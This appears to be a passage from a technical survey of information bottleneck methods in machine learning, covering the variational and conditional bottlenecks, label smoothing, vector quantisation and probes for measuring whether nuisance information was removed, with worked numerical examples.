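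Tavakoli and Bose also trained VIB networks on MNIST, with 5,000 images, a 32-component code, and a normal reference distribution fitted to the codes. These are their averages over ten runs for five of the eight values of β:

| β | Test accuracy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95.9% | 21.1 bits |
| 0.036 | 94.5% | 8.9 bits |
| 0.134 | 91.1% | 5.5 bits |
| 0.259 | 86.3% | 4.2 bits |
| 0.5 | 67.7% | 2.7 bits |

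These networks did not collapse at 0.01, but they lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy as the penalty fell from 21 bits to 4. The theorem guarantees protection against a one-bit nuisance only when the code is close to 3.3 bits, and accuracy dropped before the code became that small.

### When the input determines the label

In most classification data sets each image has one label, so on the training set the label is a function of the input. Every β between 0 and 1 then has the same optimum, a code that holds the whole label, and at β = 1 the optimum switches to an empty code. When Kolchinsky and Tracey tested this on MNIST, the switch happened near β = 0.45. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* (2019) describes the lack of intermediate solutions as a serious issue for supervised learning, one that remains when the label is only close to a function of the input.

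This makes removing nuisances easier in one respect, because nobody has to find the right setting of β. But it also means the gradual decline in the table above reflects the mismatch, the limits of the networks and the difficulty of training them, rather than the optimum of the exact objective.

The ideal trade-off curve between I(Z;X) and I(Z;Y) also contains codes of little use. One such code reports the label half the time and a blank otherwise. For ten classes, it carries 1.66 bits about the input, all of it about the label, so no code with that much information about the input carries more about the label. Neither this code nor the one that always reports the label contains nuisance information, so the blanks only remove information about the label.

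Kolchinsky and Tracey proposed squaring the penalty so that each β selects a different point on the curve. On the part of the curve where every bit is about the label, both information terms equal the same amount, r. The objective is then r − βr², which is largest at r = 1/(2β), so β = 0.25 selects 2 bits. This lets us choose the amount of information, but the code with random blanks still scores as well as any other code of the same size.

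Label smoothing also controls the amount of information in the representation. It replaces a target that puts all the probability on the correct class with one that spreads a small share α equally over all classes. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, treats a class drawn at random from the network's output probabilities as the representation. The label smoothing loss then differs from the VIB loss in two ways. Its KL divergence has the arguments in the opposite order, and it takes the logarithm after averaging over the noise instead of before.

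Kudo proved that varying α from 0 to 1 covers the whole useful part of the curve, provided no training input has two different labels and the network is flexible enough. For ten equally common classes and α = 0.1, the best output assigns probability 0.91 to the correct class and 0.01 to each of the others. A class drawn from these probabilities carries 2.6 bits of information about the input, all of it about the label.

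The result fails when labels conflict. On CIFAR-10H, which records several people's labels for each photograph, Kudo found codes with a better trade-off than label smoothing gives. This is probably because uniform smoothing ignores which classes resemble each other.

The theorem also covers only the final output, and a network could compress its output while keeping nuisance details in earlier layers. To test this, Kudo trained networks on photographs partly covered by an irrelevant handwritten digit. With label smoothing, a new classifier identified the digit less accurately from the last hidden layer, although the theory does not explain why. Methods that approach the same information trade-off can still produce networks with different properties. Kudo notes, for example, that label smoothing and other bottleneck methods behave differently under adversarial attack, where someone alters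 an input slightly to cause a mistake.

### Penalising only what the label does not explain

VIB penalises all information about the input, including the 3.3 bits that a ten-class code needs. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, penalises only the excess:

I(Z;X|Y) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y)

This is the information that Z carries about the input for somebody who already knows the label. The method minimises I(Z;X|Y) − γI(Z;Y), which is the original objective with β = 1/(1 + γ), rescaled. With exact quantities the change would make no difference. In practice it gives a different bound. Fischer replaces the single reference distribution r(z) with one for each label, b(z|y), which a small network learns. The penalty becomes

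E[log p(z|x) − log b(z|y)] ≥ I(Z;X|Y)

In the example with means at 2 and −2, each sentence now has its own reference distribution, which can match the codes exactly. The penalty is then zero, compared with 3.3 bits under VIB. A designer can also aim for a conditional penalty of zero, which means that the code holds nothing beyond the label. A VIB penalty of 10 bits is hard to interpret without knowing I(X;Y).

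Fischer compared the two methods on Fashion MNIST, small images of clothing in ten classes, using the same encoder with a four-component code. The conditional method was more accurate than VIB at all seven compression levels, even though VIB had a flexible reference distribution made of 240 Gaussians. Fischer attributes this to the tighter bound. At γ = 1, which corresponds to β = 0.5, the estimated information in both kinds of code settled at 2.3 nats, the entropy of ten equal classes. This estimate is a lower bound, so the codes may still contain some nuisance information. The networks did train, however, at a β fifty times the value at which Alemi and colleagues' MNIST networks failed.

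Strong compression does not necessarily reduce accuracy either, although it did in Tavakoli and Bose's networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a variant of the method reached 97.51% at β = 0.5 and 97.06% at about 0.007. Each figure is for the best of three networks, which Fischer selected by test accuracy, so the small difference between the figures is not strong evidence.

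Fischer also trained on images with random labels. Ordinary networks eventually memorised the labels, but VIB and conditional networks with β above about 0.0025 still had not after 100 epochs. The noise and the penalty presumably prevented memorisation by making a code that memorises the labels harder to learn. The objective alone does not explain the result, since such a code still counts as minimal and sufficient on the training set.

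### A measurable limit on nuisance information

The conditional penalty can also serve as a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues proved that

I(Z;N|Y) ≤ I(Z;X|Y) ≤ E KL(p(z|x)‖r(z|y))

The first inequality comes from applying the data processing inequality within each class, and requires only that any effect of the nuisance on the code pass through the input. The second is Fischer's bound, with r(z|y) as the reference distribution for each label. The nuisance does not have to be independent of the label. If it is, the invariance theorem gives the same upper bound on I(Z;N), since I(Z;X|Y) is the excess in that theorem.

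Anyone with labelled test data can estimate the right-hand side without listing or labelling any nuisances. A value of 0.2 bits gives the same protection as in the earlier microphone example, where an observer could guess the microphone correctly at most 76% of the time. At 20 bits, the bound is too loose to limit how often the observer guesses correctly. The bound is exact only if the reference distributions match the codes and the nuisance accounts for everything that z retains about the input within a class.

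The limit does not cover features that the label determines. Suppose every image of one type of blood cell comes from a microscope with a yellow tint. A code for the tint adds no information once the cell type is known, so the conditional penalty for it can be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary VIB penalty as well, with its own weight. This limits how much information the code can carry about the tint, but it applies equally to a code for the cell's shape with the same number of bits, so neither penalty pushes the encoder to use shape rather than tint.

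The experiments compared networks trained with neither penalty, each penalty alone, and both. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, using both penalties raised balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over classes) from 92.9% to 94.5% with all the training data, and from 63.5% to 72.2% with 1% of it. Each penalty alone also helped. The gain was larger with 1% of the data, where overfitting is more likely, as expected if the penalties suppress irrelevant variation. But accuracy does not measure how much of that variation the codes still contain.

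### Choosing directions and choosing a rate

Every method so far trains the encoder with the penalty in place, and a new β usually means a new network. Tavakoli and Bose asked which parts of the solution actually depend on β. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the exact answer is known. The best encoder first transforms X into a fixed set of uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. It then multiplies each direction by a gain α and adds noise of variance 1. If a direction has squared correlation ρ² with its counterpart in Y, then

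α² = (ρ² − β) / [β(1 − ρ²)] if β < ρ², and 0 otherwise

A direction with gain α passes ½ log₂(1 + α²) bits. At β = 0.1, two directions whose squared correlations with Y are 0.8 and 0.3 pass 2.6 bits and 1.0 bit. At β = 0.5, the first passes 1 bit and the second passes none. A direction uncorrelated with Y has a gain of zero at any positive β, so β controls only how much to keep of the directions that are relevant in the data.

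Tavakoli and Bose proved that a similar separation is possible outside the Gaussian case. If a frozen representation F(X) is sufficient, a small compressor placed after it can reach the best possible trade-off at every β. If F(X) loses a little label information, the resulting gap in the objective has a bound that depends only on the amount lost and the number of classes. The bound is loose. For MNIST, they estimated that F(X) loses 0.009 nats of label information, which gives a bound of 0.39 nats, over three times the frozen network's total prediction loss of 0.12 nats.

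A sufficient representation can still contain nuisances, so the compressor has to remove them. In the experiments, the compressor received only the ten class probabilities from a classifier trained without any information penalty.

On CIFAR-10 at β = 0.5, the VIB networks trained from scratch collapsed to an empty code and 10% accuracy, while the frozen classifier with a compressor kept about 1 bit and reached 29%. With weak compression (β = 0.005), the VIB networks had the lower prediction loss, 1.22 nats against 1.36, though they also used more information. Averaged over the four data sets, VIB still predicted better when the two methods had equal penalties above about 3 nats. Joint training can therefore produce better codes than a frozen classifier allows, but under strong compression it may fail to produce a useful one.

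## Vector quantisation: a finite codebook of allowed values

Vector quantisation (VQ) limits information by rounding, whereas the variational information bottleneck does so by adding noise. The encoder outputs a vector, and a quantiser replaces it with the nearest vector in a finite learned list, called the codebook. If the codebook has K vectors, the decoder can only receive one of K values.

In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu built vector quantisation into an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its own input. Most later work starts from their model, the VQ-VAE.

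### The VQ-VAE algorithm

A training step for one input x has four parts.

1. The encoder computes a vector z_e(x).
2. The quantiser finds the codebook vector e_k nearest to z_e(x).
3. The decoder receives e_k and rebuilds x from it.
4. The gradient of the reconstruction error at the decoder's input goes to z_e(x) unchanged, as if no rounding had happened.

The fourth part, the straight-through estimator, works around the zero gradients of a discrete code by copying the decoder's gradient at e_k to the encoder output z_e(x). The copied gradient is approximate because it is computed at e_k and not at z_e(x). *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a smooth decoder, the squared error in the gradient is at most proportional to the squared distance between these two points. A codebook that fits the encoder's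 outputs closely therefore gives more accurate gradients.

Copying the gradient bypasses the codebook, which needs its own training signal. The full loss is

−log p(x|e_k) + ‖sg[z_e(x)] − e_k‖² + w‖z_e(x) − sg[e_k]‖²

Here sg is the stop-gradient operator, which treats its argument as a constant. The first term trains the encoder and decoder. The second, the codebook term, moves the chosen vector towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment term, moves the encoder's output towards the chosen vector, because otherwise the outputs could keep growing faster than the codebook can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set w to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave similar results. They call this weight β, but it is unrelated to the β in the VIB loss, and raising it does not lower the limit on how much information the representation can carry.

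The encoder produces a grid of vectors for a photograph or a sequence of vectors for a recording, and the quantiser rounds each one separately to a codebook vector. Many later systems replace the codebook loss term with a running average, which sets each codebook vector to the mean of the encoder outputs recently rounded to it.

### A worked example with three codes

Suppose the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.6) and the codebook has three vectors.

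| Code | Vector | Squared distance from (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | (0, 0) | 1.00 |
| e₂ | (1, 1) | 0.20 |
| e₃ | (−1, 1) | 3.40 |

The quantiser picks e₂, so the decoder receives (1, 1). It would receive the same vector if the encoder had produced (0.9, 1.2). The codebook term is 0.20 and the commitment term is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05.

Suppose the reconstruction error has the gradient (0.5, −0.2) at the decoder's input. The encoder's output receives this gradient plus (−0.1, −0.2) from the commitment term, for a total of (0.4, −0.4). With a step size of 0.1, training pushes the output towards (0.76, 0.64) and moves e₂ to (0.96, 0.92). The other two codebook vectors don't move.

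### Capacity and actual use

A choice from K codes carries at most log₂ K bits, so an encoder with 256 codes is limited to 8 bits per choice, or 400 bits per second if it emits 50 codes a second. For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, van den Oord and colleagues used a grid of 32 by 32 choices from 512 codes, which holds at most 9,216 bits, compared with 393,216 for the raw pixels. In another experiment, they described a whole frame of a simulated 3D environment with three such choices, or 27 bits. A label with 1,000 classes needs only about 10 bits, so the 9,216-bit grid has room for over 9,200 bits of other detail.

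The actual amount may be lower. The input determines the code, so H(Z|X) = 0 and I(Z;X) equals the entropy of the codes. Suppose one of the 256 codes stands for silence and occurs half the time, while the others are equally common. The entropy is then 5.0 bits per code, or at most 250 bits per second. Any dependence between successive codes lowers the rate further, because earlier codes then partly predict the next one.

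A finite codebook makes the information in a quantised code fairly easy to measure. For a single code, counting how often each value occurs is enough. For a sequence, training a model to predict the codes and adding up the bits needed to encode them gives an upper estimate. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer this way to compare how complex different codes are.

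The VIB penalty has a simple value here. If the encoder picks one code with certainty and the reference distribution is uniform over all K codes, then

KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = log [1 / (1/K)] = log K

This penalty is the same for every input and every setting of the weights, so it has no gradient, and van den Oord and colleagues leave it out of the loss. Wu and Flierl (2018) point out in *Learning Product Codebooks Using Vector-Quantized Autoencoders for Image Retrieval* that the designer has already fixed the constraint by choosing the codebook size. They add a weight to the codebook and commitment terms, which affects how the encoder arranges its outputs but doesn't change the capacity. In the example with frequent silence, the penalty is 8 bits and the actual information is 5.0 bits. The difference is the mismatch between the distribution of codes and the reference distribution, which also inflates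 the penalty in VIB.

### What rounding discards

The quantiser discards the difference between the encoder's output and the chosen vector. In the worked example, this difference is (−0.2, −0.4). Training keeps it small on average, but the distance between encoder outputs may not reflect what matters for the task.

Suppose the first coordinate of the output is 1 for loud recordings and −1 for quiet ones, and the second is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on which of two similar words the speaker said. All four combinations are equally common, and the codebook has two vectors. The average squared error is smallest, at 0.01, when the vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which preserve the loudness but not the word. A codebook of (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) also carries exactly one bit and preserves the word instead, but its error is 1.

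An encoder trained with the codebook can change these scales. If the decoder is trained to predict the word, the gradient can stretch the second coordinate until the codebook separates the words. If it is trained to rebuild the sound, loudness probably accounts for more of the error, and the codebook will keep separating loud from quiet. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, built one model to rebuild radio signals and another to identify their modulation type, using the same encoder design and codebook shape. The two models have equal capacity, but only the second model's training objective favours discarding signal detail that does not help identify the modulation.

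### Codebook collapse

In practice many codes may go unused, a problem known as codebook collapse. When Fang and colleagues trained a standard quantiser with 65,536 codes on ImageNet, it used only 0.2% of them, or about 130. Each choice among 130 codes can carry about 7 bits, compared with 16 for the full codebook.

*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) attributes collapse to changes in the encoder. In the worked example, e₁ and e₃ did not move, but the update to the encoder's weights also shifts its outputs for other inputs. If outputs that were nearest to e₃ drift towards e₂, the quantiser stops selecting e₃, and e₃ receives no more updates. Larger batches should help because more codes are updated at each step, and experiments with different batch sizes supported this.

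The encoder's movement can't be the only reason some codebook vectors go unused, because Fang and colleagues kept their encoder frozen. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) gives another reason. Mapping each encoder output to its nearest vector does not guarantee that every vector is nearest to some output, so vectors that start far from the outputs may never be used. The paper adds a loss term that matches the distribution of codebook vectors to that of the outputs. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, this method used 99.6% of the codes.

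Another remedy is to reset inactive vectors to an average of recent encoder outputs, which improved reconstruction in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026). *NSVQ* (2026) describes earlier methods that choose codes partly at random, add regularisation, or pass the whole codebook through a shared transformation so that an update for one code moves all of them. NSVQ itself freezes the encoder after a period of joint training.

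Codebook collapse can help remove nuisance information, because a collapsed codebook is a tighter bottleneck. But the designer did not choose how tight it became, and a remedy that brings codes back into use also makes more room for nuisance information. Two models with the same codebook size K can therefore pass on very different amounts of information, so a fair comparison has to use the entropy of the codes.

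### Scalar and residual quantisers

Finite scalar quantisation uses rounding instead of a learned codebook. Mentzer and colleagues have the encoder output a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, then squeeze each into a fixed range and round it to one of L levels. With L = 5, each number z becomes 2 tanh(z), rounded to the nearest integer. The output (0.8, 0.6) becomes (1.33, 1.07) and then (1, 1), one of 25 possible codes. In general, d numbers with L levels each give L^d codes and a capacity of d log₂ L bits. The number of levels can also differ between numbers, so four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 codes, or about 10 bits.

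This method needs no codebook or commitment losses, and most of the models used nearly all their codes. In an image generator with about 1,000 codes, it used all of them, against 81% for VQ, with almost the same image quality. VQ did worse with larger codebooks, which Mentzer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training it. The results of Fang and colleagues support this explanation. Any grid of scalar levels is also a possible VQ codebook, so the best VQ codebook can't have a larger rounding error than the best grid of the same size. With 65,536 codes and modern training methods, the error was 0.201 for VQ and 0.231 for the best scalar method.

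Residual quantisation adds capacity in stages. A second codebook encodes the residual from the first, a third encodes the residual from the second, and the decoder receives the sum of the chosen codes. In the worked example, the first stage leaves a residual of (−0.2, −0.4). If the second codebook contains (−0.25, −0.5), the sum is (0.75, 0.5), and the squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.0125. With Q stages of K codes each, the capacity is Q log₂ K bits per vector.

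*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the rates of many speech systems. The audio codec EnCodec, for example, emits 75 vectors a second and uses 1,024 codes per stage. One stage passes at most 750 bits per second and the maximum of 32 stages passes 24,000, both far more than the words need. Later stages restore fine detail of every kind, so a voice or a background hum that the first stage discarded can return. Dropping the later stages removes that detail, but the stages are ordered from coarse to fine, not from relevant to irrelevant, so a loud hum could still take up part of the first stage.

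### Comparison with the variational information bottleneck

| | VIB | Vector quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Soft penalty on the average information | Hard cap of log₂ K bits per choice |
| Code | Noisy, different at each draw | Deterministic |
| Rate | Varies with the input | Same number of bits for every input, unless a later step compresses the codes |
| Training | Unbiased gradients, but β needs tuning and the code may become empty | Approximate gradients and unused codes, but no information weight to tune |

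The hard cap holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. The VIB penalty only discourages large amounts of information on average, and an unusual input can still produce a code far from the reference distribution. However, the cap does not discourage the encoder from using all the capacity below it. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the input determines the class, and a single code identifies it. With K = 10, the invariance theorem implies that the code carries no information about a nuisance that is independent of the class. With K = 16 the theorem allows up to 0.7 bits, and with K = 512 up to 5.7 bits. As long as the decoder's output does not change, the VQ-VAE loss is the same whether or not the encoder uses this extra capacity, whereas the VIB penalty increases with every extra bit.

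Because a quantised code is deterministic, reading it repeatedly also reveals nothing new, whereas averaging several draws of a VIB code can reveal information that is not apparent from a single draw. However, two almost identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of a quantisation boundary and receive quite different codes, which can make the representation less robust to small changes in the input.

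At a fixed rate, a 400-bit-per-second code uses as many bits for a second of silence as for a second of speech, whereas a VIB encoder can send almost nothing for the silence. Compressing the quantised codes afterwards, by giving common codes shorter descriptions, recovers some of this saving.

Van den Oord and colleagues report that VQ-VAE avoids a common failure of variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which a powerful decoder ignores the code. This is plausible because the encoder in a standard VAE can lower its penalty by sending no information, while the corresponding penalty in a VQ-VAE is constant. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the VQ-VAE did slightly worse than the continuous model, needing 4.67 bits to encode each colour value of an image compared with 4.51. An earlier type of discrete model needed 5.14.

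### Adding an information penalty to a codebook

Several hybrid methods add a VIB penalty so that a quantised code does not simply fill its capacity. With a hard choice of code the penalty is constant, so these methods make the choice random. Wu and Flierl (2018), in *Variational Information Bottleneck on Vector Quantized Autoencoders*, analyse a scheme that picks code k with a probability proportional to exp(−‖z_e(x) − e_k‖²). The penalty becomes

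KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = log K − H(Z|X = x)

In the example with three codes, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.67 and 0.03, and their entropy is 1.05 bits. The penalty is 1.58 − 1.05 = 0.53 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for a hard choice. The penalty would be zero if the encoder output (0, 1), which is equally far from all three vectors and so carries no information about the input.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic's classifier uses random choices of this kind. Its loss is the prediction loss plus β times the sum of the KL penalty, the codebook term and the commitment term. The KL penalty pulls the encoder's output towards a point between the codes, while the commitment term pulls it towards one of them. β multiplies both terms, so increasing it does not necessarily strengthen compression.

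Tucker (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed another hybrid, VQ-VIB, for artificial agents that communicate in discrete signals. The encoder draws a noisy vector as in VIB, and the quantiser then rounds it to the nearest code. By the data processing inequality, rounding cannot add information, so the VIB penalty is an upper bound on the information in the rounded code, in addition to the log₂ K limit.

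Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) found in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* that raising the penalty in this method did not always reduce the number of codes in use. A noisy encoder can spread each input over many codes, which lowers the information the codes carry about the input but leaves them all in use. Their version picks codes at random, with probabilities based on distance, and penalises the entropy of the distribution over codes. On Fashion MNIST, with 1,000 codes available, a stronger penalty merged five kinds of clothing, including coats, shirts and dresses, into one code.

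They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to sort the images into three broad groups, using one labelled example of each. With the best penalty strength, accuracy was about 70%, compared with 55% for the earlier VQ-VIB and 40% for a continuous code. Weaker and stronger penalties gave lower accuracy. This fits the idea that the penalty first removes distracting detail and then, as it gets stronger, useful detail too, though we can't tell from accuracy alone which details remain. Using two or four codes per image improved reconstruction but worsened learning from few examples. Peng and colleagues explain that many discrete codes together approximate a continuous one.

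### A fixed bit budget in place of the penalty

*Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (Binucci and Banelli, 2026) argues that a code with a tight bit budget does not need the penalty. It starts from the jointly Gaussian case described earlier, where rounding error can replace the noise in each direction. With r bits for a direction of variance s, the error has a variance of about s · 2^(−2r), an approximation that works best when the rounding is fine. The bits must still be divided among the directions.

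Suppose two directions have equal variance, their squared correlations with Y are 0.8 and 0.3, and there are 4 bits to encode both. With an ideal quantiser, a direction with squared correlation ρ² encoded with r bits keeps −½ log₂[1 − ρ²(1 − 2^(−2r))] bits of information about Y.

| Bits for the first direction | Bits for the second | Information about Y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.15 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 1.30 bits |
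| 2 | 2 | 1.24 bits |

Minimising the rounding error would split the bits evenly because the variances are equal, whereas maximising information about Y would give more bits to the first direction. If a third direction had the same variance but no correlation with Y, minimising the rounding error would give it a third of the bits, and maximising information about Y would give it none.

Binucci and Banelli tested such rules on simulated data with 70 quantities to predict and budgets of 50 to 250 bits. Maximising the task information gave better predictions than minimising the rounding error. Adding the information penalty made almost no difference when all directions were available. When they tuned the penalty so that both methods used the same number of directions, it made predictions worse because it assigned too many bits to a few directions.

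For non-Gaussian data, they train a VQ-VAE without an information penalty, replacing the reconstruction term with the prediction loss. This network clearly outperformed their linear Gaussian method at estimating the 3D positions of 17 body joints from 2D image coordinates. Neither method has an information penalty, so the evidence against using one comes from the Gaussian simulations.

Their criterion is also prediction error, and nuisance information raises that error only if it displaces useful information. When 50 bits must describe 70 quantities, nearly every bit is needed, so the task itself discourages the encoder from keeping nuisance information. Using one of 512 codes to represent ten classes leaves 5.7 bits spare, and dropping the penalty then removes the only term in the loss that discourages the encoder from filling them with nuisance information.

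## How to test whether a nuisance has been removed

Finding out whether a nuisance has been removed requires testing the trained encoder, because the size of its code does not show whether spare capacity holds nuisance information or is unused. High task accuracy does not show this either, because a decoder can ignore part of the code. In Kudo's experiment on photographs partly covered by digits, label smoothing made the digit harder to recover but did not significantly improve accuracy on the photographs.

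Networks also learn features that are useful for tasks they weren't trained for. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) compares models trained for another task and then adapted to predict a sensitive attribute with models trained from scratch to predict it. When the new training set was 2% the size of the original, the adapted models did better on six of seven data sets, by up to 13 percentage points.

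Accuracy can even be high because of the nuisance. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) discusses a data set of electrical brain recordings (EEG) labelled by chronic stress. An earlier evaluation had reported up to 90% accuracy with the same people in the training and test data. When Lin and colleagues used different people for training and testing, three pretrained models scored between 43% and 50%, no better than guessing. The earlier model had probably recognised people rather than stress.

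### Probes

The most common test is to train a probe to predict the nuisance N from the frozen representation Z. If L is its average prediction loss on new examples, then

I(Z;N) ≥ H(N) − L

The entropy of the nuisance, H(N), minus a probe's loss gives a lower bound on how much information the code contains about the nuisance. VIB uses the same bound for the label. Suppose N is one of ten equally common digits, so H(N) is 3.3 bits, and the probe's loss is 2 bits. The code then contains at least 1.3 bits about the digit. If the loss is 3.3 bits, the bound is zero, which rules nothing out because information is never negative. A successful probe therefore proves that nuisance information is present, but when a probe fails, a different one might still extract some. An upper bound requires another method, such as the conditional penalty of Zhang and colleagues.

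*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two explanations for low probe accuracy: the information may be absent, or the probe may not be expressive enough. A linear probe, for example, can use only weighted sums of the code's components. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common argument that probes should be simple because a complex one may find features the original network does not use. This matters when explaining the network, but removal depends on what any later model could extract from the code, so a removal test should include strong probes as well.

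The probe also has to be a new classifier, trained after the encoder. In adversarial training, an encoder learns to produce representations from which a second network, the adversary, trained at the same time, cannot predict the nuisance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary's accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for most of training. A separate classifier trained afterwards on the same representation still recovered a substantial amount of the protected attribute, because the encoder had only learned to counter that particular adversary. Similarly, in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a new logistic regression probe, but considerable information about the attributes remained.

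*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* also tests a stronger attack, which transforms the representation to undo the adversarial training before predicting the attribute. The transformation made the attack much more accurate. The improvement was smaller when training had also penalised I(Z;X), which is some evidence that the penalty removes information that adversarial training alone leaves hidden in the representation.

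### Identity that a linear probe misses

Lin and colleagues show how much the choice of probe can matter. They took representations of five-second EEG recordings from three pretrained models and applied a method called LEACE, which removes the directions along which the averages for different people differ. Afterwards, a linear probe could no longer identify people better than chance. They then tried a small nonlinear network. These are the results for REVE, the model with the most identity information left, as percentages of correct identifications averaged over people:

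| Data set | Chance | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Nonlinear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep deprivation, 36 people | 2.8 | 97.3 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
| Stress, 17 people | 5.9 | 98.0 | 5.3 | 40.0 |
| Dementia, 65 people | 1.5 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Mental arithmetic, 36 people | 2.8 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

For the other two models, the nonlinear probe never did better than about twice chance, though a stronger probe might.

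Equal averages do not imply equal distributions. Suppose one component of the code is 1 or −1 for the first person and 3 or −3 for the second, with each sign equally common. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression cannot use this component to tell the two people apart, but a probe that squares it identifies the person every time. Lin and colleagues point out that LEACE guarantees only that linear prediction fails.

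In the mental-arithmetic data, where each person was recorded both at rest and while calculating, even this partial removal raised accuracy at telling the two states apart by 6 to 12 percentage points.

### Information beyond the intended content

A probe can predict the nuisance even when the encoder is not at fault. In the earlier example, two speakers each read their own sentence 90% of the time, so speaker and sentence are correlated, and even a code for the sentence alone carries 0.53 bits about the speaker. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a correlation between an unwanted feature and the task label can also keep adversarial training from removing that feature.

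A better question in such cases is how much the code reveals about the nuisance to somebody who already knows the intended content C:

I(N;Z|C) = H(N|C) − H(N|C,Z)

*Conditional probing* (2021) estimates this kind of quantity as the difference in loss between two probes. The first receives C and a vector of zeros in place of the code Z, and the second receives both C and Z. The paper contrasts this with a simpler comparison between a probe that receives only C and one that receives only Z. The two methods can disagree, as the speaker example shows. In that example, C is the sentence and all values are in bits.

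| What Z contains | I(N;Z) | I(N;Z) − I(N;C) | I(N;Z\|C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence and speaker | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A voice cue that is right about the speaker 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0.21 |

In the last row, the cue's errors are unrelated to the sentence. The cue and the sentence are equally informative about the speaker, so the simple comparison gives zero, even though the cue adds information the sentence doesn't contain.

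A result of zero means that the code adds no nuisance information to C, though the code may still contain nuisance information that is also in C. A weak second probe makes the leakage estimate too low, and a weak first probe makes it too high because the estimate then counts information that C already contained as coming from the code.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-understandable concepts, such as an object's colour, then computes its answer from the components of its representation that encode them. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that these models have no real bottleneck. Training requires each component to predict its concept but does not penalise any other information the component contains.

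They tested this with the conditional method, using small neural networks as the two probes. They divided the result by H(N) to get the fraction of the uncertainty about the nuisance that the code removes beyond what the concepts already remove. They also trained versions with Fischer's conditional information penalty, using the concept in place of the label and applying the penalty to each component separately.

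The Shapes3D data set contains computer-generated images of objects in a room. The task was to identify the object's shape, the concepts were its colour and size, and its orientation was a nuisance irrelevant to the task. For CIFAR-10, a language model generated 143 attributes, of which 64 were the concepts and the other 79, all correlated with the class, were the nuisances.

| Model | Shapes3D: orientation leakage | Shapes3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: average leakage | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
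|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 42.7% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Concept bottleneck | 20.6% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| With a weak penalty | 0.0% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| With a strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

The ordinary network always identified the shape correctly but still kept much of the information about orientation. The concept model kept about half as much, and a weak penalty removed the rest without reducing accuracy. A strong penalty reduced accuracy almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. Colour and size reveal almost nothing about shape, so information about shape also counted as leakage under the penalty. The choice of C therefore determines both what the method removes and what counts as a fault in the test.

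The penalty barely helped on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on highly varied data, and suggest that it depends on the capacity of the underlying network. Most nuisances have no labels, so they also looked for substitute measures that need only the concepts and the codes. One of these, the Oracle Information Score, compares correlations between components with correlations between concepts. Its rank correlation with the measured leakage ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across five data sets.

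### A discriminator for complex nuisances

A classifier is a poor probe when the nuisance has a huge number of possible values. Achille and Soatto faced this problem in their test of the invariance theory, which used MNIST digits covered by ten randomly placed squares of 4 by 4 pixels. There are more than 10²¹ ways to place the squares on a 28-by-28 image. Instead of predicting the pattern, they trained a discriminator D(z;n), which receives a code and a pattern and estimates the probability that the code came from an image chosen at random rather than from one with that pattern. The best possible discriminator is

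D(z;n) = p(z) / [p(z) + p(z|n)]

It follows that log[(1 − D)/D] equals log[p(z|n)/p(z)], and the average of this over matching codes and patterns is I(Z;N). A matching pair with D = 0.1 contributes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 gives an estimate of zero, whether the code contains no information about the pattern or the discriminator has failed to learn. An overconfident discriminator can also give too high an estimate, so this estimate, unlike a probe's, is not a lower bound. Achille and Soatto say that the quality of the approximation is not guaranteed.

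They trained digit classifiers with different penalties on the information in the weights. As the representation, they used the last convolutional layer before the output, which has 9,408 numbers. As the information in the weights fell, the representation's estimated information about the squares also fell, while its information about the digit stayed constant. This supports their theory, but the experiment does not directly test the VIB penalty, which applies to activations rather than weights.

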